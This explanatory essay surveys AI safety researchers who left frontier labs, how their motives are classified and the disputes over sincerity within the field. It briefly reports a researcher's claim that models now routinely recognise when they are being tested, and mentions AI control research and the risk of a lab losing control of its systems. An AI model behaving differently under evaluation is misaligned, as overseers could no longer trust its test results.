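# Leaving an AI lab to work on safety from outside: the dispute, the "Real Safetyist" insult and the costs

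## Safety researchers inside and outside the AI labs

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The worst harm that people in the field consider is human extinction. Some of them work at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Others work at testing organisations, nonprofits, universities and government institutes, or they write and campaign. The two groups read the same papers and often know each other well, but they disagree about where a worried person can do more good. Insiders can study the newest systems and argue with the people who build them, while outsiders can criticise the companies freely. Many outsiders also think that insiders' work helps a dangerous project along. People who switch sides may lose money, friendships and standing, and people in the dispute have used taunts such as "Real Safetyist".

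### What the labs and their safety staff do

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general AI models. They train these models in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model learns from very large amounts of data, mostly by predicting the next piece of a text, and the training process adjusts it when the prediction is wrong. Later training makes the model able to hold a conversation or carry out a task.

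Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, and much of it has consisted of pretraining at larger scale. In January 2020, a group at OpenAI published scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its training data, computing power and number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it). OpenAI's models grew from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 (2019) to 175 billion in GPT-3 (2020).

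Safety staff do several jobs. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Interpretability researchers examine a model's inner workings to learn how it reaches its answers. Others test models for dangerous abilities before release, or write the company's rules for how to respond when a test finds one. OpenAI, for instance, announced a Preparedness team in October 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. People in these jobs can be as frightened as anyone outside. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed a departing colleague's statement that staff there earnestly believe AI could kill all of humanity (Fortune, 2026).

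In practice, safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI agent to pursue a goal that nobody can write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A second program learned to predict those choices, and the agent then trained on the predictions. People had to judge less than one percent of what the agent did, and one early agent learned to do backflips in a simulated world.

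Dario Amodei, who oversaw this safety work at OpenAI, wanted to try the method on language. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that this required a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". So safety researchers helped build GPT-2 and then GPT-3, and human feedback later made such models well-behaved enough to sell. Insiders and outsiders still argue about whether this work counts as safety or capabilities research.

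### Who works outside

Independent evaluators, such as the California nonprofit METR, test AI systems or a lab's safety practices. Research nonprofits choose their own problems. Redwood Research, for example, studies how a company could keep using an AI system safely even if the system had hostile aims. Governments have their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and does research for the British government.

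Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is a prominent academic voice on AI safety. Fortune (2025) listed him among the leading researchers who share the fears of a safety researcher who had left OpenAI. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger whose readers overlap heavily with the AI safety field. The campaign group PauseAI organises protests and lobbying for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems.

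These outsiders differ a good deal in what they can see. An evaluator or a government institute usually needs a company's cooperation to examine a model before release. A campaigner needs nobody's permission but has to rely on public information. Academics have also long been short of equipment. According to Hao's history of OpenAI, when Amodei proposed training GPT-3 on ten thousand specialised chips at once, doctoral students at MIT and Stanford considered ten a luxury. Anyone who believed the dangers would appear first in the largest models had a practical reason to work for a company that could afford to train them.

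### Why worried researchers joined the builders

Besides their equipment, the labs attracted safety researchers because several had been founded by people who were already worried about AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human. His co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that it might be best to pause as such systems came close and analyse them in minute detail. OpenAI's founders presented their organisation as a safeguard against the misuse of powerful AI. Researchers who joined these labs hoped to influence the people building such systems, or to build them themselves, when caution would matter most.

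The hope depended on building powerful AI early. In Hao's account, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, so that it could use its lead to work on safety. Some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. Labs still make the argument for moving fast. As Fortune summarised it in September 2026, they want to be first because they think no rival will act as responsibly. Anthropic rejects the strongest version of this argument, and told Fortune (2025) that Amodei had never claimed that only his company could build safe and powerful AI. He speaks instead of a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems and a careful company prompts the others to follow.

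Anthropic itself began with departures from OpenAI. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, then its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. "A handful" of colleagues were joining him in a new project, which they expected to "focus less on product development and more on research". The announcement was friendly, and nobody in it mentioned a disagreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, looked forward to a collaborative relationship, and Amodei told his coworkers that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities.

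The group that left OpenAI included safety researchers such as Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, and people central to the company's scaling work, such as Tom Brown, first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3. Amodei said in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) that the group believed models would keep getting better with more computing power, and that scale alone would not make them safe. They founded Anthropic in 2021 and acted on both beliefs there.

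Amodei's later explanations have been much sharper than the farewell. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said the group left because it did not feel OpenAI's leaders took safety seriously. In an interview covered by The Decoder, he attributed the break to lost trust in the leaders' sincerity and denied that it was a technical dispute. He said that although he had led the GPT-3 project, top leaders made the decisions on governance, safety studies and release strategy. His sister Daniela Amodei, another co-founder, gives a milder account. She said at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something".

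These accounts can all be true, but each came from people with a stake in how the departure was seen. Both sides had reason to keep the 2020 announcement pleasant because it was a public goodbye. The harsher story dates from years when Anthropic and OpenAI were direct competitors, and it favors Anthropic, which markets itself as the safer of the two. The record firmly establishes that a group with strong safety credentials left OpenAI together and immediately started another company to build large models.

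The Anthropic founders left OpenAI to start another AI lab. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 human-feedback paper, quit OpenAI at about the same time but went to work outside the labs, founding a research nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic also moved closer to products than its founders had expected. By 2023 it had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon, and in October 2026 Fortune reported on its filing for a stock market listing, with seven co-founders holding nearly equal stakes.

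### One social circle in 2022

Outsiders mostly welcomed the new company, Anthropic. Careers advisers in the field recommended it to engineers, and sympathetic donors invested. In a 2022 essay about how odd this was, Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community", with Exxon on the capabilities side and Greenpeace on the safety side. Everyone would go to the same parties, and occasionally an activist would leave to become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety worked like that. Two of its biggest teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic had just raised $580 million, and by his account most of it came from rationalists and effective altruists. Much of the AI safety field grew up in these two overlapping movements, one concerned with clear reasoning and the other with doing the most good.

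Many people in that circle thought that AI might end the world and that delaying it offered the best chance of survival, yet they were not even a little cold to friends who took jobs making AI more powerful. Alexander explained this mainly by the race between companies. He argued that a shaming campaign would do the most damage to the companies that would respond to it, which he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down or their staff quit, the lead would pass to firms such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He described the choice as one between superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 and from China in 2048.

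Alexander said that the dates were invented and had no estimate of the real gap, but the argument depends on its length. If the gap is four years, a careful leader looks worth protecting. He conceded that if it were thirty years, researchers might use the time to solve the problem, and slowing the leaders down would look much better.

His other reasons for not turning on the labs were about what the safety side could lose. The labs paid for safety teams that did good work and gave them access to the latest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety, but a fight might lead them to see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Companies on good terms with the field might also agree to stopgap measures or help to draft regulation. Alexander thought the case for turning on the labs was weak, but he also had concerns about staying on good terms with them.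 When he asked people who worked on AI policy what the plan was, they tended to say that somebody else was working on it.

Alexander, a member of the circle, wrote the essay as an ironic sketch and did not survey anyone. He also noted some dissent, writing that the absence of hostility was the question he got most often on the subject and citing two pieces by people who wanted to slow AI down. The essay describes the field in the months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the labs were smaller, the public was paying little attention, and most of the public resignations over safety were still to come.

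### Exit, voice and loyalty

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman set out a standard theory of the choice that a worried insider faces. It describes what customers and members do when a firm or an organisation gets worse. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines exit as withdrawing from the relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. A person can use both. Economists had mostly studied exit, where the unhappy customer buys elsewhere and the firm notices the lost sale. Hirschman wanted to persuade them that complaints could also repair a failing organisation, sometimes better than exit could.

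In the book, a credible threat of exit strengthens voice, because managers have more reason to listen to a complaint from somebody who could leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained loudest, tend to leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which kept running badly despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain moved their goods by road instead, and public money cushioned the railway against the loss. Loyalty, in his sense, is an attachment that makes members put off leaving in the hope of reform, which gives voice more time to work. But members so loyal that they would never leave cannot credibly threaten to.

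In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an article first published in 1974 that shares its title with his book, Hirschman (1980) decided that he had been too timid about voice. Speaking up normally takes time and effort, but people may find it rewarding in itself when the public interest is at stake. He predicted that buyers would respond to an ugly car by going elsewhere and to an unsafe one by protesting. He also argued for voice where nobody yet knows how to provide a service well, because customers who leave silently give the supplier almost none of the detailed information in a complaint. A supplier may not even notice departures if dissatisfied customers circulate among equally unsatisfactory competitors, each gaining new customers as fast as it loses old ones.

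He also corrected his earlier assumption that leaving involves no loss unless loyalty is present. A firm that has spent time and money training a specialised supplier would have to do so again if it switched, so it has a reason to stay and argue.

By this reasoning, an unsafe technology that its own makers poorly understand should produce a great deal of voice. But Amodei's account of 2020 suggests that voice depends on trust and a shared vision. In an interview reported by Business Today (2026), he said there is no use in arguing with people whom you do not trust and whose vision you do not share.

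A safety researcher at a lab can use voice, by pressing managers to delay a release or run another test, or exit, by resigning. Loyalty to colleagues or to the company's stated mission can postpone the resignation for years. Leading researchers move between labs so readily that Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described the industry as one tightly connected ecosystem. This mobility makes a threat to leave believable, but it also makes it easy for a company to lose its best internal critics and replace them.

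## What counts as leaving over safety

Researchers leave AI labs for reasons such as better pay, a new project, a family move or a quarrel with a manager, and people worried about safety may have those reasons too. In the strict sense, a person has left a lab over safety if they publicly gave safety as a reason for leaving and then worked on AI safety outside any frontier lab. Few of the best-known departures clearly meet both conditions.

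Outsiders cannot observe a motive, so they rely on the person's own explanation. If the explanation is public, former colleagues can dispute it and the company can respond. The condition about later work separates people who have given up on frontier labs from those who gave up on one lab and moved to another.

By this standard, the founders of Anthropic did not leave OpenAI over safety. According to the Uruguayan newspaper El Observador, Benjamin Mann, one of the founders, later said on a podcast that they had felt safety was not the priority at the decisive moment. But they did not say so in their farewell, and then started another lab.

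### Eleven departures

Jan Leike falls outside the definition, although he gave one of the plainest safety reasons on record for leaving a lab. He co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He then joined Anthropic, where he became co-lead of the Alignment Science team (PC Gamer, *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also moved to Anthropic that year to concentrate on safe AI (Fortune, 2024). Both men went to another frontier lab, so their moves are poor evidence that safety people should work outside labs altogether.

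Leike's co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, resigned the same week and gave no safety reason. Fortune (2024) reported that he called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. He later founded his own AI company. He may still have left over safety. Many observers assumed so because people close to events described him as a driving force behind the board's brief removal of Sam Altman in November 2023.

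Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, meets every condition. He told Vox, as quoted by The Decoder, that he had joined with substantial hope that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but had slowly stopped believing it would. That August he and a former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to the California state senator behind SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful models. They said OpenAI's complaints about the bill did not seem to be in good faith.

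Joe Benton is the clearest case from Anthropic. He left its safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR, the independent evaluator, and explained why in a post on 11 September. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports his argument that companies were underinvesting in safety and that one of them could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He wanted companies to disclose safety incidents and near-misses. He also wanted independent assessors, doing work close to his new job at METR, to confirm that companies met minimum standards.

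Four people who left OpenAI in late 2024 gave milder reasons for leaving. Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October because he wanted to speak on policy independently of the industry. He explained this without accusing anyone. OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team when he left. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him, resigned the next month after almost three and a half years. In a message to colleagues that she also published, she linked her decision to his departure and the end of the team, according to Futurism. She added that "some of the shifts" of the past year had unsettled her, without saying which, and asked colleagues to consider that OpenAI's approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

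Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, left OpenAI in November 2024 because he doubted that his work there would benefit the world. Steven Adler, who had led safety work on product launches and longer-term systems, also left late that year but did not announce it until 27 January 2025. He criticized the whole race to AGI, arguing that even a lab that wants to be careful has to speed up when others can cut corners to catch up. Readers took his fear of the race as his reason for leaving, though he mentioned the two together without quite saying that one had caused the other.

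Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter is even harder to classify. Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, and his last day was 9 February 2026. In the letter, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he warned of danger from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He gave no example, but said in a footnote that he had discussed the matter in internal documents, which confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing. He also praised his colleagues warmly and said that he had achieved what he wanted to at the company. He hoped to write, take a poetry degree and do more coaching and group work.

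Journalists read Sharma's letter differently. CNN wrote that he did not say why he was leaving, while El Observador listed him among people who had left with a public complaint about safety. Anthropic told CNN that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. Sharma did voice a worry about Anthropic's conduct, but it was one of several, and most of his plans did not involve AI safety work.

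Whether Zoë Hitzig left over safety depends on what the word covers. She announced her resignation from OpenAI in a *New York Times* essay two days after Sharma's last day, citing the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, she wrote, and advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knew how to detect or prevent. OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected the company to weaken these promises because the new business would give it "strong incentives to override its own rules", as Tech Brew's *One exit after another* quoted her. Her argument about commercial pressure and broken rules is much the same as the one people make about catastrophic risk, although someone whose main fear is human extinction might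 call her concern consumer protection.

Joshua Achiam led OpenAI's mission alignment team, seven people whose task was to keep the company's work true to its founding purpose. OpenAI dissolved the team in February 2026. Achiam told the newsletter Platformer that the team's research was wrapping up, and he took the title of chief futurist. He left the company in July. Without a stated reason, the fact that he left after the team was dissolved is not enough to call this a safety resignation.

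Jacob Coxon's resignation was the most widely read, though he did not hold a safety job. He left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, most of it at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. In his view, many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic understood but could not get out of the race. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He publicly gave safety as his reason, but whether he meets the condition about later work depends on whether warning the public in posts and interviews counts as safety work.

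Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. But he feared that pressure to race would force it to skip steps in overseeing its models. He also said that the models had become harder to monitor because they now routinely recognised when somebody was testing them. He knew the technology well, and he resigned over what he expected Anthropic to do rather than over any misconduct he claimed to have seen there.

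Of the eleven, only Kokotajlo and Benton qualify without any generosity in the reading.

| Person, lab and date of leaving | Reason, in the person's words where possible | Was safety the reason? | Was it public? | Safety work outside the labs? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | "I gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" | Yes | Yes | Yes, policy advocacy | The Decoder |
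| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Yes | Yes | No, joined Anthropic | PC Gamer |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | To be among the "industry-independent voices" on policy | Partly | Yes | Yes, policy work | PC Gamer |
| Richard Ngo, OpenAI, November 2024 | Found it hard to trust that his work would benefit the world (paraphrased from Spanish) | Partly | Yes | Yes, independent research | El Observador |
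| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI, November 2024 | "I can pursue this more effectively externally" | Partly | Yes | Stated as her plan | Futurism |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, late 2024 | "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" | Implied | Yes, in January 2025 | Yes, independent writing | Nolan |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | Partly | Yes | No, planned to write and study poetry | Sharma |
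| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | "deep reservations" about advertising | In a broad sense | Yes | Unclear | CNN |
| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI, July 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Tech Brew, on his February change of role |
| Joe Benton, Anthropic, August 2026 | "I want to work from the outside" | Yes | Yes, two weeks later | Yes, METR | Rai |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The labs are "gambling with our lives" | Yes | Yes | Arguably, public warnings | Huamani |

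### Protest or preference

People who personally know those who left disagree about how to describe them. In early 2025, commenters argued about this under *Ten people on the inside* (2025), an essay by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research about what a few worried employees could achieve at a careless AI company. A reader asked whether the essay implied that fewer safety staff should quit in protest at poor safety policies.

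Shlegeris replied that he had talked to many people who left leading AI companies because they thought their employer was not cautious enough. He would not usually say they left "in protest", since most never directly criticised the company afterwards. In his experience, they mainly found the company very unpleasant to work at and thought their research would go better elsewhere.

A commenter whom others called Zac went further. He thought that perhaps only one or two safety people had ever quit a leading lab to protest its safety policies, and that none of them had seen staying as "a viable option". He argued that if people leave because they expect to be more effective elsewhere, it makes little sense to discuss whether they should protest less.

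Another participant, counting differently, said that around six people had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they announced they were leaving, and that their criticism was strong by ordinary professional standards. This participant said that Kokotajlo, Saunders, Ngo, Adler and Brundage had all left within about a year with prominent public messages, and had used their departures to protest against OpenAI's safety policies even if those policies had not driven them out. Someone objected that neither Brundage nor Ngo had given safety policies as a reason for leaving. The participant who had named them conceded the point about Brundage's statement, but thought that Brundage's harsh writing about OpenAI since then made the connection clear enough, while admitting that this was partly guesswork.

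Ngo then seems to have answered for himself. A commenter who had left OpenAI replied to the competing interpretations of Ngo's message, writing that untrustworthy leadership had been a significant factor in their decision to leave, but bad safety policies had not. They wished OpenAI would adopt better security measures. But they thought someone leaving over security should first check what measures the company has and raise specific objections internally, and said they hadn't done enough of either. They were also sympathetic to the view that nobody yet knows which safety policies a lab should adopt, and thought many of the policies safety people had pushed for were largely for show.

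Part of the quarrel was therefore about what "safety policies" means. If the term covers whether leaders keep their promises and whether they let former staff criticise the company, several more of these departures count as protests. One participant accepted that the two sides had probably misunderstood each other for this reason.

The two sides were also looking at different people. Shlegeris drew on private conversations, presumably many with people who never publicly explained why they left. Those who saw the departures as protests drew on public statements, and people who make such statements when they leave are more likely to be protesting. It could easily be true that most people who leave over safety go quietly to work they prefer and that most of the famous ones meant to protest.

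In Hirschman's terms, somebody who leaves quietly for a better research job uses exit alone, while Leike and Coxon combined exit with voice and gained an audience that few current employees have. The strict definition covers both kinds of leaver, provided that the quiet one gives a reason somewhere in public. Outsiders can check a protester's claim about the company, but a quiet leaver's preference for working elsewhere is mostly evidence about that person's own prospects.

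One commenter raised the more cynical possibility that people who cannot meet a company's expectations may say they quit over safety because it sounds better than quitting over poor performance. The commenter hoped this was not so and gave no example. The suspicion is hard to dismiss in general, but it is weaker when leaving cost the person money. Coxon, for instance, left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested.

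### Counting the leavers

The most quoted number comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024) in August 2024, for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. That is a loss of nearly half within several months. Besides Leike and Sutskever, Goldman named eight who had gone, including Schulman and the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up".

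Kokotajlo counted only people who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, so the 30 did not include staff who made current products safer. His estimate covers everyone in that group who left, whatever their reasons. He could not speak for all of them, though he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. Some had gone to a rival lab. Some members of the dissolved Superalignment team had moved to other teams at OpenAI, where they could continue similar work. He did not compare the losses with turnover elsewhere in the company, which was also losing senior people at the time.

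Two months later, Fortune dropped some of these qualifications when it wrote that it had "become clear" that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had departed. Kokotajlo had made a rougher claim about a smaller group. The Decoder published a separate count that year of seven or more safety researchers lost from OpenAI, a minimum that is half of Kokotajlo's figure but compatible with it.

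Press lists of public departures have the opposite weakness. They name individuals and mostly give their reasons, but miss anyone who kept quiet. El Observador called Coxon's exit the twelfth since the creation of Anthropic, counting the whole founding group as one departure and adding eleven people who had complained publicly. Eight of the eleven had left OpenAI in 2024 or were known for criticism of it from that year: Saunders, Kokotajlo, Leike, Ngo, Campbell, Gretchen Krueger, Carroll Wainwright and Todor Markov. The other three, all from 2026, were Sharma, Coxon and Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, who resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon.

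The newspaper said it left out Sutskever because he had not publicly blamed safety, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief, because only later reports linked her exit to tension over the pace of development. It also left out Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI had fired. But Brundage, Adler and Hitzig are also missing, although all three publicly explained why they left. The list does include Kalinowski, whose objections to surveillance and autonomous weapons are no closer to a narrow idea of AI safety than Hitzig's objection to advertising. Another editor applying similar rules could count nine people or fifteen.

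A safety dispute can lie behind a dismissal as well as a resignation. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 after she had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation false, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Lists of resignations omit her because she was fired.

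### Quiet leavers and worried stayers

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time as Benton, but no list from that September could have included him, because he did not publish his reasons until 26 November 2026. He had joined the company in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he quit partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He then spent three months talking to people at other labs and in AI safety, and some of his reservations grew stronger. The delay made his account fuller, but it is now harder to tell how much of his later view he held when he resigned.

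Other reasons for leaving become public only through leaks, or remain unclear. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to a later account in The American Bazaar, he said in an internal message that he was frustrated that the company had become more reluctant to publish research critical of AI. Without the leak, his departure would have looked like an ordinary job change. Two co-founders of xAI left within a day of each other in February 2026, and their friendly farewells gave almost no indication of why. Elon Musk suggested that a reorganisation had required the company to part with some people, so it was unclear whether they had chosen to leave.

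Google DeepMind barely appears in these lists, which may be partly because of how its people leave. Alex Turner, who evaluated the safety of its AI systems, left in June 2026 and later warned on Australian television that AI systems with broad powers might use biological laboratories to cause a pandemic, according to Sky News Arabia. That warning does not establish why he left. The link to safety is easier to judge for David Robinson, a former safety official at OpenAI, who announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October in an essay urging AI companies to learn from safety work in other industries.

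The lists also leave out people who share the leavers' fears but keep their jobs. Kokotajlo still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI when he described the exodus. Hubinger was one of several prominent Anthropic employees who publicly endorsed Coxon's view of the danger. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) identified this support as the difference from earlier resignations. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the United States to support an international effort to slow AI development deliberately. That is more than a hundred signatures for every departure on El Observador's list. The signatures show that worry about the race is a poor predictor of who will quit, though signing is much easier than resigning, and a person can want all the labs to slow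 down together without wanting to leave one of them.

Anthropic reported about 5,300 employees in the filing for its stock market listing, up from roughly 1,000 in November 2024, according to Sukheja in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. Sharma, Benton, Coxon and Zarkesh make up fewer than one in a thousand of that staff, and Zarkesh wrote that not many people leave the company. But departures may be more common among safety researchers than this comparison makes them look, since most employees of a company that size do other work and many had only recently arrived. At OpenAI in 2024, Kokotajlo's small group lost nearly half its members while the company was growing.

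A proper rate of leaving over safety would compare the people who left for that reason with colleagues who had the same worries and the same opportunity to go. Public lists name only some of those who left, and not every worried colleague signs a petition. Leike belongs in both groups because he resigned from OpenAI over safety in 2024 and signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 as an Anthropic employee.

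## The "Real Safetyist" insult and the social cost of leaving or staying

The taunt "Real Safetyist" has no traceable published source, and nobody has established who coined it or when. Its target is also unclear. One guess is that it mocks people who leave labs for claiming to be purer than the colleagues they left behind. Another is that it sarcastically denies that someone who still works at a lab cares about safety.

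"Safetyist" on its own is easier to find in print. Wooden, in *A Call To Rhetorical Arms Against Safetyists*, promotes it as an insult for people he considers absurdly cautious. He admits this is schoolyard name-calling and hopes the word will sting the way "sexist" does, but his targets have nothing to do with AI. Within the AI field the word can be neutral, as in the online essay *AI Safety at a crossroads*, which mentions people "who self-identify as AI Safetyists". Most of the taunt's force must therefore come from "real", which implies that some other safety person is a fake.

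An accusation like that changes the subject of an argument. Suppose a researcher at Anthropic defends her job by saying that the company is more careful than its rivals and so should stay ahead of them. A critic can ask how big the lead is, whether the rivals are really more reckless, or whether Anthropic has ever slowed down when it had the chance. Evidence on any of these points might change one of their minds. If the critic instead says that she is not really a safety person, they are arguing about her motives. Nobody else can observe those, and an insincere researcher would defend herself in the same words.

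### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) that people who call themselves part of the AI safety community had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A believes that superintelligence is inevitable, whether because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, so its own company or country had better build it first. Camp B believes that racing to build it is a mistake because it could end in tyranny or extinction. He thought Camp A also tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines.

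He cited two public statements as evidence. People from both camps, including Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. A second statement, which Tegmark helped to organise in 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely and with public support. He personally offered it to the chief executives of all the American frontier companies, and none signed.

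The signatures show a disagreement about policy but very little about anyone's motives, and Tegmark did not claim otherwise. He warned that predicting a person's camp from who paid them would be too simple. He also mentioned an employee of a leading company who had told Tegmark he would sign if he did not fear the professional consequences.

Several people who replied still disliked the division. One of them, Raemon, thought it tracked something real but worried about "reifying the groups more into existence", and said the title encouraged polarisation. Raemon also pointed out that the scheme did not separate people who would never build superintelligence from people who would build it once it was safe. Others answered that, for now, both groups want to stop the race. One person fitted both camps. They had given up on the idea of building superintelligence before someone evil did, but they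 expected Camp B to fail, so they still worked on making Camp A's project less deadly and helped Camp B where they saw a chance.

The argument turned to sincerity when another participant suggested regrouping people by what they considered feasible. Some work on building superintelligence safely because they see almost no chance of stopping the race. Others try to stop the race because they think building superintelligence safely under competitive pressure is nearly impossible. A third group is unsure and tries to get resources to both efforts. Under this grouping, everyone could be honest, since the groups differ only in their forecasts.

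A critic replied that the third group "is fake" and really belonged to the first, which was also fake. The critic thought public statements about extinction risk were so insincere that it made little sense to treat them as positions. In this view, people who say they do alignment research and oppose racing actually support racing, and the field dismisses the few sincere ones as irrelevant weirdos.

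Someone objected that people can honestly hold a view that others find confused, and that it is wrong to call a picture of twelve fake people and eight real ones a picture of fake people. The critic answered that camps attract money, staff and influence more or less as a unit, so outsiders have to judge them that way. The critic compared this to calling a cake poisonous when it is mostly poison, even if some of it is flour. The critic guessed that almost nobody who claimed the middle position should be funded on the assumption that they were sincere, but admitted that this could be wrong. The critic based the charge on an impression of the sort of people who attend the field's conferences, and did not examine what any individual had done.

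A reputation for insincerity could seriously harm a researcher in a field this small. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community that trains its own young researchers, funds them and publishes their work, largely outside the established journals. The same few hundred people may decide on a researcher's grant, read their papers and meet them at parties. But nobody in the thread gave an example of a researcher losing a grant or a job over a camp label, so this harm remains a plausible fear.

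Some people who wanted to put pressure on Camp A did not doubt its honesty. A supporter of Camp B wrote that holding Camp A's position did not make a person immoral, but also that "sometimes you have to shame people" to keep your family alive. A supporter of Camp A likewise criticized the other side's strategy, complaining that advocates of an international ban had not worked out how to get one while Russia was at war in Europe and China was threatening Taiwan. Both were angry, but facts could in principle have answered either complaint.

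### Suspicion of leavers

People who resign publicly quickly face questions about their motives. When several senior staff left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, Tech Brew called it "loud quitting" and noted that Mrinank Sharma's lofty farewell letter on leaving Anthropic had footnotes. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* was harsher, calling the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" and saying that such resignations are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving or for a startup they are about to launch.

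That suspicion fits Sharma badly, because he was leaving to write and study poetry. Landymore conceded that any angle Sharma had did not seem to involve the AI industry. But he then pointed out that a footnote of Sharma's cited a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism", and that one of the writers behind its shared pseudonym is a New Age guru accused of sexually exploiting his followers. The association makes Sharma look foolish, but it has no bearing on his claim that people at Anthropic face pressure to set their values aside.

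The complaint about specifics is fairer, and other people who left have faced it too. When current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness in 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. People who leave are limited in how they can respond. Sharma had said confidentiality agreements kept him from sharing the documents setting out his concerns. Someone who honours such an agreement looks evasive, but would take a legal risk by breaking it.

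Vagueness also lets readers supply their own story, and the friendly readings of Sharma's letter went as far beyond his words as the mocking one did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* linked the letter to Anthropic's need to raise billions, its acceptance of money from authoritarian governments and its work with the American military, none of which Sharma had named. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) described the pressure to set aside what matters as something the safety team faced, although Sharma had written about the whole organisation.

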